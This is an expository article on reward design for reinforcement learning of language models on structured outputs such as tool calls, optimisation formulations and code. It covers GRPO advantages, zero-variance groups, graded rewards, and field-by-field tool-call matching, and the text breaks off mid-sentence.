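# Matching rewards and solver rewards for training language models on structured outputs

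## Structured outputs and the ways a program can check them

A structured output is text that a language model writes in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar that other software can read. Tool calls, the most familiar kind, are short messages, usually in the field-and-value format JSON, that name a function for software to run and give its arguments. Database queries, plans, optimisation models, logical formulas, formal proofs and chemical notation are also structured outputs. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026), for example, tests models on writing molecules as SMILES strings, as well as on writing JSON and three programming languages.

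Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write such outputs. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A program can compute the reward for structured outputs. A *matching reward* compares the output itself with a *reference answer*, which is a stored correct output or the stored result that a correct output should produce. A *solver reward* depends on what a *solver* returns when it receives the model's output. A solver is a program, such as an optimiser, planner or theorem prover, that searches for an answer to a formally stated problem. Some outputs need neither, because a program can test them directly.

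For JSON, grammar is mostly a solved problem. *Less Is More* (2026) notes that the major model providers can now force JSON to follow a schema, a list of the permitted fields and their types, though even the strongest models still make mistakes in rarer formats. The usual technique is constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema (*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, 2026). Reinforcement learning can also teach form. In *RL-Struct* (2025), it raised the share of the model's answers to school maths problems that were valid JSON from 25.5% to 85.4%. But a schema can't catch a valid tool call that books a flight to the wrong city, so the reward also has the harder job of scoring the content.

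### Why a program can do the scoring

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns their preferences and supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies the reward instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the name came with the training recipe for the Tülu 3 models, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. A *checker*, meaning any program that turns an output into a verdict or a score, takes little compute to run and needs no annotators. This matters because training can require many checks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in correctness prover, and a single training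 run called the prover about 200,000 times.

The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate complete worked examples that somebody has to produce. Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* that an example for an optimisation problem needs a derivation and code for one particular solver. Both are expensive to produce, and the code ties the model to that solver's interface. Their reinforcement learning needs only the problem and its final answer. The two methods are often combined. Guan and colleagues, for example, use a little SFT to teach the model the syntax of a solver it hardly knows, then switch to reinforcement learning.

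Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on ten hard optimisation tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model gave valid answers to 56.8% of the test problems after SFT on 10,000 solutions from a larger model, and to 93.1% after reinforcement learning. SFT also lowered the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks by 12 points, while reinforcement learning raised them by about 3. The two methods were closer on average answer quality, measured relative to a heuristic program with invalid answers counted as zero, at 43.0% for SFT and 46.6% for reinforcement learning. Dividing by the share of valid answers gives an average quality of roughly 76% and 50% for the valid answers alone, so those from the SFT model tended to be better.

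### One step of GRPO

Most of this work trains models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One GRPO step on a single prompt works as follows.

1. The model writes $G$ separate attempts at the prompt. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and together they form a *group*. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question; Tan used 8.
2. The checker scores every rollout, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
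3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

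where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose one rollout in a group of $G = 4$ is right and scores 1, while the other three score 0. The mean is 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 with $k$ successes, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{3}/4 \approx 0.433$. The successful rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The four advantages add up to zero. The exact numbers depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$ gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. If all four rollouts had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

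Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimate the expected reward with a second neural network, the critic. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that the critic has to be about as large as the model and becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or binary. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. It keeps PPO's clipping, which means that once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion since sampling, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Tan set the limits at 28% upwards and 20% downwards. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself.

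Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the update gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a rollout that succeeds because of one good step has its filler reinforced too. For structured outputs, this also means that an all-or-nothing reward can penalize correct fields. If a tool call has nine correct fields and one wrong one, and other rollouts in the group are fully right, the update makes all ten fields less likely.

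### What the program checks, and how it gives credit

Papers often call a reward "sparse", which tends to conflate what the program checks with how it gives credit. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) contrasts sparse rewards from a verifier with dense rewards from a learned model. *PEARL* (2026) calls its rewards sparse because the correctness of an optimisation model is typically known only after execution. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) associates sparse binary rewards with reference answers. These pairings are common in practice, but none is necessary.

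The simplest thing a program can check is the text of the output. The maths checkers in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) extract an answer from the response, normalise it and compare it with a reference. This comparison can fail when the notation differs. Gupta and Joshi give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but do not match as strings.

If the output proposes a solution, a program can check whether the solution is valid. It can confirm that a completed puzzle obeys the rules, that a plan reaches its goal, or that each step of a proof follows. The problem contains the rules, so the program doesn't need a stored answer.

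A program can also run the output and check the result. It can send a query to a database, run code on test inputs, or pass an optimisation model to a solver. In *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), the language model writes a mathematical formulation and then code, and the check uses the objective value the solver produces from that code.

The most demanding check is whether an output agrees in meaning with a reference statement, or satisfies a specification, in every possible case. In one of Guan and colleagues' problems, at most 60% of a golf course's carts may be golf carts, and the rest are pull carts. With $x$ golf carts and $y$ pull carts, a model could write the same constraint as either $x \le 0.6(x+y)$ or $y \ge \tfrac{2}{3}x$. For computer programs, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) contrasts unit tests, which cover a fraction of the possible inputs, with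 a program verifier, which covers them all. The verifier reduces the code and its specification to logical statements and passes them to an SMT solver, which is a solver for logical formulas that can include arithmetic. If the language is expressive enough, no program can settle every such question.

How to check an output and how much credit to give it are separate choices. With a *sparse reward*, the model gets credit only when the whole output is right. A *graded reward* has intermediate values for outputs that are partly right or that fail less badly.

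Matching rewards can require an exact match or give partial credit. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains a model to pick the database columns needed to answer a question. One version of its reward requires exactly the target set of columns, and another gives a continuous score based on how much of the target set the model picks and how many unneeded columns it includes. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) scores short answers by either exact match or F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

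Solver rewards also differ in whether they give partial credit. Guan and colleagues give 1 if the code runs and the solver's outcome agrees with the stored one, within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ for numbers, and 0 otherwise (a separate term covers layout). *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives 0.1 to code that fails to run, $1 - w$ to code that runs and yields an objective value, and 1 to code whose value also matches, where $w$ is a weight the designers choose. Tan's reward for Dafny programs, which an automated solver helps to verify, is 1.0 for a program that verifies, 0.1 for one that only compiles, and 0 otherwise.

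When training goes wrong, it helps to consider the checker and the granularity of credit separately. If the model almost never earns a reward, finer credit may help without any change to the checker. But finer credit won't fix a checker that accepts wrong outputs.

### Three items and a bag

The knapsack problem, one of the ten tasks in *Forge*, is to pack as much value as possible into a bag with a weight limit. In a small case, the bag holds a weight of 7, and there are three items to choose from. Item A has weight 3 and value 4, item B has weight 4 and value 5, and item C has weight 5 and value 6.

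Suppose the model answers "A and B". A program can confirm that these items fit by adding 3 and 4, and it can add their values to get 9. Those sums don't show whether another choice beats 9, so to check that, the program needs a stored reference or a solver. With three items, the solver could loop over all eight subsets, but with fifty items there are about $10^{15}$ subsets. Lin and colleagues make the general point that checking feasibility and computing a value usually take little computation, even where finding the optimum is impractical.

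A check of this kind is much more informative when the output fails it. An overweight bag is certainly wrong, but a bag within the weight limit may still be a poor answer, as an empty bag would be. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this on logic-grid puzzles with a checker that tested only format and the permitted values. Every answer it rejected was wrong, but so were 73% of the answers it accepted from a 4-billion-parameter model.

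The bag example also shows how the check and the credit combine. A group of four rollouts can be scored in three ways. The first gives 1 to any choice that fits, and the second gives 1 only to the best choice. The third, the graded rule from *Forge*, gives −1.5 to a choice that does not fit and scores any other choice as its value divided by a baseline (here 9). Advantages are in brackets.

| Choice | Weight | Value | Fits | Is the best | Graded |
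|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.44 (+0.30) |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.67 (+0.53) |
| A and B | 7 | 9 | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.00 (+0.87) |
| B and C | 9 | 11 | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | −1.50 (−1.70) |

"Fits" and "is the best" are both all-or-nothing checks, but only "is the best" needs the number 9. The graded rule also uses the 9, but it gives partial credit. Under this rule, even the weak choice of A alone gets a positive advantage, because the overweight bag lowers the group's mean so much. *Forge* takes its baseline from a heuristic program, so the ratio measures closeness to a good answer that may not be the best one. Lin and colleagues use no baseline and rank the rollouts in a group against each other, which is enough for GRPO because advantages are relative.

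The model can also write the optimisation problem instead of choosing items. A correct *formulation*, a formal statement of the problem for a solver, is to maximise $4a + 5b + 6c$ subject to $3a + 4b + 5c \le 7$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ each 0 or 1. This output contains no selection of items to weigh, so a solver has to run the formulation first. The program can then compare the value the solver returns, 9, with the stored value, also 9.

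Two formulations can give the same value and still describe different problems. If the model omits the limit of one of each item and lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any whole numbers from 0 up, the solver still returns 9. If the bag holds 6 instead of 7, the correct formulation gives 6 (item C), but the faulty one gives 8 (two copies of A). Unless the numbers happen to expose the error, the program can catch it only by comparing the meaning of the two formulations.

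| What the program checks | Does it need a reference answer? | Does it need a solver? |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the output | Yes, except for form alone | No |
| The validity of a proposed solution | No, but showing that it is the best takes a reference or a solver | No, with the same exception |
| The result of running the output | Usually: a stored result | Only if the output is a formulation |
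| The meaning of the output | Yes: a reference formulation or a specification | Usually |

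## What a sparse reward does to GRPO

Under a sparse reward, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all the rollouts in its group fail or all of them succeed. Such a group is called a *zero-variance group*. Hard prompts usually produce zero-variance groups, which wastes the compute used to generate the rollouts.

### The chance of a zero-variance group

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, and its $G$ rollouts are independent. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. These outcomes exclude each other, so the chance of a zero-variance group is their sum:

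$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time and writes eight rollouts, the chance that all eight get the same reward is almost exactly $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$, so the model learns nothing from about 92% of such groups. With 64 rollouts, it is still 53%. If the model solves the prompt half the time, the chance with eight rollouts is $2 \times 0.5^8$, which is under 1%.

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 4$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
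|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | about 0 |

A model's average success rate can make zero-variance groups seem much rarer than they are. If the model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the rest, the average is 50%, but every group is zero-variance. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule that the probability of a zero-variance group, averaged over all the prompts, is at least as high as the formula gives for the average $p$. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the formula is convex in $p$, meaning that its graph curves upwards.

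In their data, with groups of two and an average success rate of 32.5%, the formula gives 56% if all prompts are equally hard, but 90% when they apply it to each prompt's own success rate. The 90% is probably too high. They report a success rate of 0 for 57.5% of prompts and 1 for 22.5%, and both the 32.5% average and the 90% figure follow exactly if the remaining prompts are all at 50%. Two rollouts per prompt would produce this pattern, and with only two rollouts, many prompts look more extreme than they are.

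### Rates in real training runs

Nie and colleagues also logged 800 groups of four rollouts from one training run of a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. About 69% of the groups were zero-variance. All four rollouts were wrong in 55% of the 800 groups and right in 14.5%.

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, also with groups of four. They found that 83% of rollouts scored zero, which they call reward collapse, and that 74% of groups were zero-variance. If every problem had the same 17% success rate throughout training, the formula would predict only 48%. The remaining 26 percentage points come from differences between problems and between stages of training, since the model earned hardly any reward in roughly the first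 600 steps.

Even in groups of eight, the scores are often all identical. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model attempted 37,970 maths problems eight times each, and 51.4% of the problems gave eight identical scores. Training doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on competition maths, again with $G = 8$, with zero-variance groups in 53.6% of the early steps and 61.8% of the late ones. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) offers a plausible reason for such a rise. As the model improves, it starts to solve the medium prompts every time but keeps failing the hardest ones, so fewer prompts give mixed results.

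It is less clear how much these groups hurt the final model. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two variants of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. They found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems whose rollouts were all wrong and the variant's test score relative to the better of the two. This is weak evidence that all-wrong groups cause poor performance, because a weaker model fails more problems whatever made it weak. The experiments that change the number of zero-variance groups are more informative.

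Sometimes every rollout fails for reasons outside the training algorithm. Verma describes a run on an arithmetic puzzle in which the length limit cut off every rollout before the answer, so every group was all wrong. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens reduced truncation to about 3%, and the model then learned the task almost perfectly. In another run, the reward was exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could never do the task. Verma recommends logging the shares of all-wrong and all-right groups separately, since all-wrong groups suggest that the task is too hard or the pipeline is broken, while all-right groups suggest that the task is too easy.

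### What the standard deviation does to small differences

When a group does have mixed results, dividing by the standard deviation increases the weight of rare outcomes. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, so the success gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 1/8}{\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

and each failure gets about −0.38. In a group with four successes and four failures, the advantages are only +1 and −1. (With the other convention for the standard deviation, which Koyluoglu uses, the lone success gets 2.47.) For a lone success in a group of any size, the advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 7.9 when $G = 64$.

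Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare success, which seems reasonable, but it also removes all information about how large the differences were. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but one gets 0.01 for slightly tidier formatting. The mean is now 0.00125 and the standard deviation is also a hundred times smaller than before, so the tidy failure gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a right answer among seven wrong ones.

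This happens constantly with tiered rewards, which are common for code and optimisation models. Under Tan's reward for Dafny programs (1.0 for verifying, 0.1 for only compiling), if one program in a group of eight compiles and none verifies, that program gets the full advantage of 2.65. If another program verifies, the one that only compiles gets about −0.11. How strongly training reinforces compiling therefore depends mostly on the rest of the group and little on the tier's value of 0.1. This may be fine when compiling is a real step towards verifying, but when the difference between two failures is noise, GRPO amplifies that noise to full strength.

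One fix is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The tidy failure then gets an advantage of 0.00875 and the lone success 0.875. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested this while training a model to write competition code with a graded reward. Its method did better without the division on all five benchmarks, but the difference was 2.4 points on problems from the Codeforces contest site and less than 1.5 points on each of the others.

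### Larger groups

A larger group is more likely to have mixed results, but it doesn't make successes more frequent. If the model solves each prompt 1% of the time, 64 rollouts contain 0.64 successes on average, however they are grouped. Dividing them into eight groups of eight gives 0.62 mixed groups on average, while keeping them in one group of 64 gives 0.47. So for a fixed number of rollouts, using larger groups produces fewer mixed groups, though each rare success gets a larger advantage.

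Still, larger groups greatly improved accuracy in the GSM8K experiments of Nie and colleagues. The untrained model scored 25.5% on the test problems. After 200 steps of GRPO, it scored 28.4% with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight. The larger groups also used more compute because they required more generation per prompt.

Giving extra rollouts only to the prompts that need them takes less compute. Zhang and colleagues start with eight rollouts per prompt. If all eight fail, they add two at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Their full method used about 48% less compute than GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and had slightly better test scores. Most of the saving seems to have come from another part of the method, which discards many rollouts before the update and trains on fewer than five per prompt.

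### Discarding groups after generating them

The best-known remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which comes from the training recipe in *DAPO* (2025). It requires every group in the batch to contain more than 0 and fewer than $G$ correct answers. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that the program generates rollouts for more prompts than it needs, then filters out the zero-variance groups, to keep the number of prompts in each update constant.

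Each update then has a full batch of useful groups, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute. If a share $z$ of groups is zero-variance, the program must generate $1/(1-z)$ groups for each one it keeps. That is about two groups at Koyluoglu's rate of 51.4%. For prompts that the model solves 1% of the time, with $G = 8$, it is 13 groups, or roughly 100 rollouts.

Dynamic sampling does poorly in the published comparisons that count these rollouts. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including the tokens in discarded groups. On small Qwen3 models, dynamic sampling finished 1.8 points below standard GRPO. Koyluoglu found that, to reach the same accuracy, the DAPO recipe needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as a method that picks prompts in advance. Dynamic sampling makes more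 sense when updates take a lot of compute and generation takes little.

### Choosing prompts before generating

If we could predict which prompts will give mixed results, we could skip generating rollouts for the others. Under a 0/1 reward, the ideal prompts are those the model solves half the time, because they produce the fewest zero-variance groups and the largest updates. Koyluoglu proves that the sum of the absolute advantages in a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which peaks when half the rollouts succeed. In a group of eight, a single success has a large advantage, but the absolute advantages sum to only 5.3, compared with 8 when four rollouts succeed.

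Koyluoglu's method sorts the prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model gets right. During training, it keeps a running estimate of how much the rewards in each bin vary, and draws mostly from the bins where they vary most. It sometimes returns to the other bins, since the model may have improved on them. On maths problems, this removed between 55% and 96% of the zero-variance groups, depending on the batch settings. The untrained model scored 37.5% on the test. Training raised the best accuracy to 41.6% without the method and 42.9% with it, so the gain was about a third larger.

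These figures include only the rollouts generated during training. Sorting the prompts took eight attempts at each of 37,970 problems, or about 304,000 rollouts, which is over nine times the largest training budget in the study. That may be worth it for a developer who reuses the same sorted prompts over many runs, but not for a single small run.

Singh, Chen and colleagues avoid the sorting by predicting success from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, which requires no generated tokens. For each update they draw 24 candidate prompts, then train on the six whose predicted success is nearest 50%, plus two chosen at random. At equal token budgets, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, and did not change significantly on the other four.

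The filter increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but accuracy did not improve most where that share rose most. An average success rate below 50% on the candidate prompts did predict a gain. In that case, the filter moved training towards easier prompts. Aiming the filter at prompts with a 25% success rate instead eliminated the gain on both models. So reducing the number of zero-variance groups isn't enough by itself, because it also matters which prompts replace them.

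Most of the gain also came from learning faster. On the model that benefited most, the lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training ran twice as long. Standard GRPO with double the initial learning rate came within half a point of the filter on both models.

Prompt selection also can't help when $p = 0$ for every available prompt, because the model never solves any of them. The options are then to add easier prompts, teach the model some of the task with SFT, or change the reward.

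### A fixed baseline instead of the group mean

The advantage in a zero-variance group is zero only because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Nie and colleagues replace the mean with a fixed reference, so that the advantage is

$$A = 2r - 1$$

which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, whatever happened in the rest of the group. In an all-wrong group, the update makes all the sampled answers less likely. Probabilities add up to one, so other answers must become more likely. They prove that, on average, the update from such groups raises the chance that at least one of $G$ rollouts will succeed.

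| Baseline | GSM8K score, $G = 4$ | GSM8K score, $G = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean (GRPO) | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed reference | 73.8% | 85.8% |

At $G = 4$, the fixed reference beat the group mean by 45 points, and the worst of its seven runs beat the best of seven with the group mean. I am cautious about expecting a similarly large gap elsewhere.

The theory predicts a much smaller effect, because the choice of baseline mainly changes how noisy the update is, not its average direction. Nie and colleagues themselves calculate that, for a success rate of 25% and $G = 4$, the average update with the fixed reference is only about 1.4 times as large as GRPO's.

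They conclude that the scores depend on whether zero-variance groups contribute at all, and point to a third method that reached 45.9% even though its average update was smaller than GRPO's. But every method used the same learning rate, so GRPO might have done better with a different one. The starting score of 25.5% is also very low for a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, so some of the improvement may come from finishing or formatting answers. The scores above come from the model's single most likely answer. When they sampled many answers per problem, pass@1 (the share of single attempts that are right) rose by only 11.9 points, and pass@100 (the share of problems with at least one right answer in 100) rose by 2.2.

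Any baseline can also give only limited help on the hardest prompts. The average push towards right answers depends on how quickly $p$ changes with the model's parameters, which is proportional to $p$. If the model almost never writes a right answer, making its wrong answers less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely.

Zhang and colleagues use a milder version, in which the baseline for zero-variance groups is $(c+1)/(n+2)$, where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ rollouts. With no successes in eight rollouts, the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0, so each failed rollout scores slightly below it. They did not report a separate score for this change in their main comparison, so its contribution is hard to judge.

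### Graded rewards and what they change

A graded reward can give different scores to the rollouts in a group even when none is fully correct. If a tool call has ten fields, a call with nine correct fields can score higher than one with two, and the model can learn from the difference before it writes a perfect call.

A graded reward risks teaching the model to collect partial credit. Suppose the model can write a safe output, which is never fully right but always scores 0.6 under the graded reward, or a risky one, which is fully right half the time and otherwise scores 0. A sparse reward gives the safe output 0 and the risky one 0.5 on average, so training favours the risky one. Under the graded reward, training favours the safe one, and the model ends up never solving the task.

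*Potential-based shaping* is a way to add intermediate rewards without this risk. It gives each intermediate state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how close the state is to success. A step from $s$ to the next state $s'$ earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that in tasks that end, the final states must have a potential of zero. The guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor estimate of progress.

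Potential-based shaping doesn't change how outputs rank because the intermediate terms cancel, as *Length Value Model* (2026) explains. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a tool call with four fields, and let $\Phi$ be 0.25 for each correct field so far. The model receives an extra 0.25 each time it gets a field right. When the call ends, the potential drops to zero and the model loses all the extra reward it has received. The extra rewards add up to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, here 0, whichever output the model writes.

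In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the extra rewards from potential-based shaping add up to the same total for each rollout, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping therefore has no effect if training gives each whole rollout a single advantage. It can only matter when different steps get different credit. *PGPO* (2026), for example, estimates potentials from the group's results and uses the differences in potential between successive states to credit an agent's individual steps.

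A graded score for a whole output therefore can't both change GRPO's advantages and keep this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts training favours, and that a bonus on every step can favour longer ones. The guarantee also covers only the best possible policy, not what a model will learn in a limited number of updates, so experiments are needed to tell whether a particular graded reward helps.

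### Partial credit for passing tests

Code is a good domain for testing partial credit, because a program that fails overall may still pass some of its tests. Wang and colleagues compared several rewards that give such credit. With a 0/1 reward for passing every test, 60% to 70% of their groups of ten were zero-variance. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed made this much less common, but the resulting model was worse than the one from plain GRPO on three of the five benchmarks and only slightly better on the other two. On Codeforces problems, it scored 29.4%, compared with 31.6% for plain GRPO.

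Their explanation is that easy tests outnumber hard ones. For 53% of the training problems, more than 90% of the tests were ones the untrained model passed over 80% of the time. On a problem with 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones, a program that passes only the 18 easy tests scores 0.9. A program that passes both hard tests but has a small bug that breaks four easy ones scores 0.8. The second program may be closer to a full solution, but it scores lower.

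VeRPO gives a test less weight when more attempts pass it and when more of the other tests are similarly difficult, so a large cluster of easy tests counts for much less. It also keeps a separate 0/1 reward for passing every test. For most of training, fewer than 25% of groups had zero variance.

| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing (GRPO) | 43.3% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
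| Fraction of tests passed | 43.5% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests only | 45.2% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| VeRPO in full | 45.7% | 33.1% | 40.4% |

The weighted tests beat plain GRPO even without the 0/1 reward, so partial credit can help a lot. But the share of zero-variance groups is a poor guide to whether it will, because the plain fraction reduced that share and still did harm.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of partial credit for a 122-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks in a Linux terminal. Each task has a program that checks a list of assertions about the result, and the reward is the number that pass, divided by 20. They chose the count over the fraction that pass because harder tasks in their data have more assertions. For example, passing 10 of 20 assertions earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1.

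Yang and colleagues' run with a 0/1 reward raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 43.8% to 47.2%. Two runs with the graded reward started from an SFT model at 49.4% and reached 59.9% and 64.0%. The gains were larger with partial credit, but the runs also differed in their training tasks and starting model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

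These runs used PPO with a critic. In standard GRPO, it would make no difference whether the reward was a count or a fraction. All the rollouts in a group face the same assertions, so the two rewards differ only by a constant factor, which dividing by the standard deviation removes. When Yang and colleagues tried GRPO with the same graded reward, the model scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while their main PPO run had reached 56.2% after 10. The gap is four tasks in a short trial, so it is weak evidence about GRPO in general. It does suggest that a graded reward doesn't guarantee fast progress on long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute and GRPO needs several attempts at every task.

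### The price of finer credit

A *dense reward* gives different parts of a rollout different credit, instead of one advantage for the whole rollout. One way to compute it is to cut the rollout at several points, have the model write several continuations from each cut, and measure how often they end in a right answer. If the success rate goes up between two cuts, the text between them gets positive credit.

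Singh, Chen and colleagues tested this on maths problems, with five cuts per rollout and four continuations from each. After the same number of updates, the model trained with the dense reward was 1.5 points ahead of the one trained with standard GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all the generated tokens, so the same token budget allowed 50 updates with the dense reward and 584 with standard GRPO. At that budget, the model trained with the dense reward was 14.3 points behind.

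Counting tokens somewhat overstates the compute the continuations need, because the program only generates and scores them and doesn't train on them. At equal training time, the deficit was 7.8 points. Using one continuation per cut instead of four narrowed it to 2.2 points. In a further test, none of four variants of the dense reward beat standard GRPO when given the same training time.

This result applies to credit that takes extra generation to compute. For structured outputs, partial credit often comes from checks the program does anyway, such as comparing each field or running each test. Wang and colleagues' weighting of test results needed no extra tokens and added 0.10 seconds to each training step, less than 0.02% of the total time.

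## Comparing the output with a reference answer

A matching reward works well if the task has only one correct output, or if the program can rewrite every correct output into one standard form. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris, and the only suitable tool is `get_weather`, which takes one parameter, `city`. There is really only one right call, so the program can store it and compare the model's output with it.

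Most tool calls come close to having a single correct answer. But a call can leave out an optional parameter or spell out its default value, and there are many good ways to write the text of an email. Comparison with a reference works much less well for database queries and optimisation models, because very different texts can be equally correct, so most researchers working on them run the output instead.

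### From text to a comparable form

The program first finds the tool call in the model's response and parses the JSON text into a dictionary of names and values, so spacing and field order don't affect the comparison. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) give this as an advantage over SFT, which penalises harmless changes in argument order.

Next, the program normalises the values. In Python, the numbers 5 and 5.0 are equal, but the number 5 and the string "5" are not, so the designer has to decide whether a quoted number counts as right. The safest choice is to copy the real tool's behaviour, so the checker should reject the string if the tool does. Normalising too much also causes errors. For instance, putting everything in lower case makes "US" and "us" the same.

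An output value can have the same meaning as the reference value and still be unusable. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) study models that pick the right tool for a Spanish request but write the argument values in English. The values are correct translations, but a food-ordering system that expects Spanish can't use them. A checker that compared only meanings would accept these calls. But the researchers found exact matching too strict for free-form values, so their measure of a fully correct call combines exact matching with semantic similarity.

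If the answer contains several calls, the program also has to pair predicted calls with reference calls before comparing them. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) uses the pairing that gives the highest total score. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler greedy rule that takes the reference calls in order and pairs each with the best unused prediction for the same tool.

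The greedy rule can give an output a lower score than the best pairing would. Suppose the reference has one call for the weather in Paris, followed by one for Rome. The model gets the Rome call right, but in the Paris call it names the parameter `town` instead of `city`. Under the weights in *MATCH*, a call scores 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right parameter names, and 0.3 for the right values. The greedy rule first pairs the Paris reference with the model's Rome call, which scores 0.7 because only the value is wrong. It then pairs the Rome reference with the faulty Paris call, which scores 0.4. The average is 0.55, whereas the best pairing gives 0.70. If the reference had listed Rome first, the greedy rule would also have given 0.70.

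### Scoring a call with one wrong value

Suppose the user asks about the weather in Paris and the model calls `get_weather` with `city` set to "Lyon". The tool and parameter names are right, but the value is wrong. An all-or-nothing reward gives this call 0, the same as a call to an unrelated tool.

Qian and colleagues score it field by field. An answer can earn one point for its tool names, one point per reference call for the parameter names, and one point for each parameter value. The points for names depend on overlap, meaning the number of names that the output and the reference share, divided by the number of distinct names in either. The reward is then

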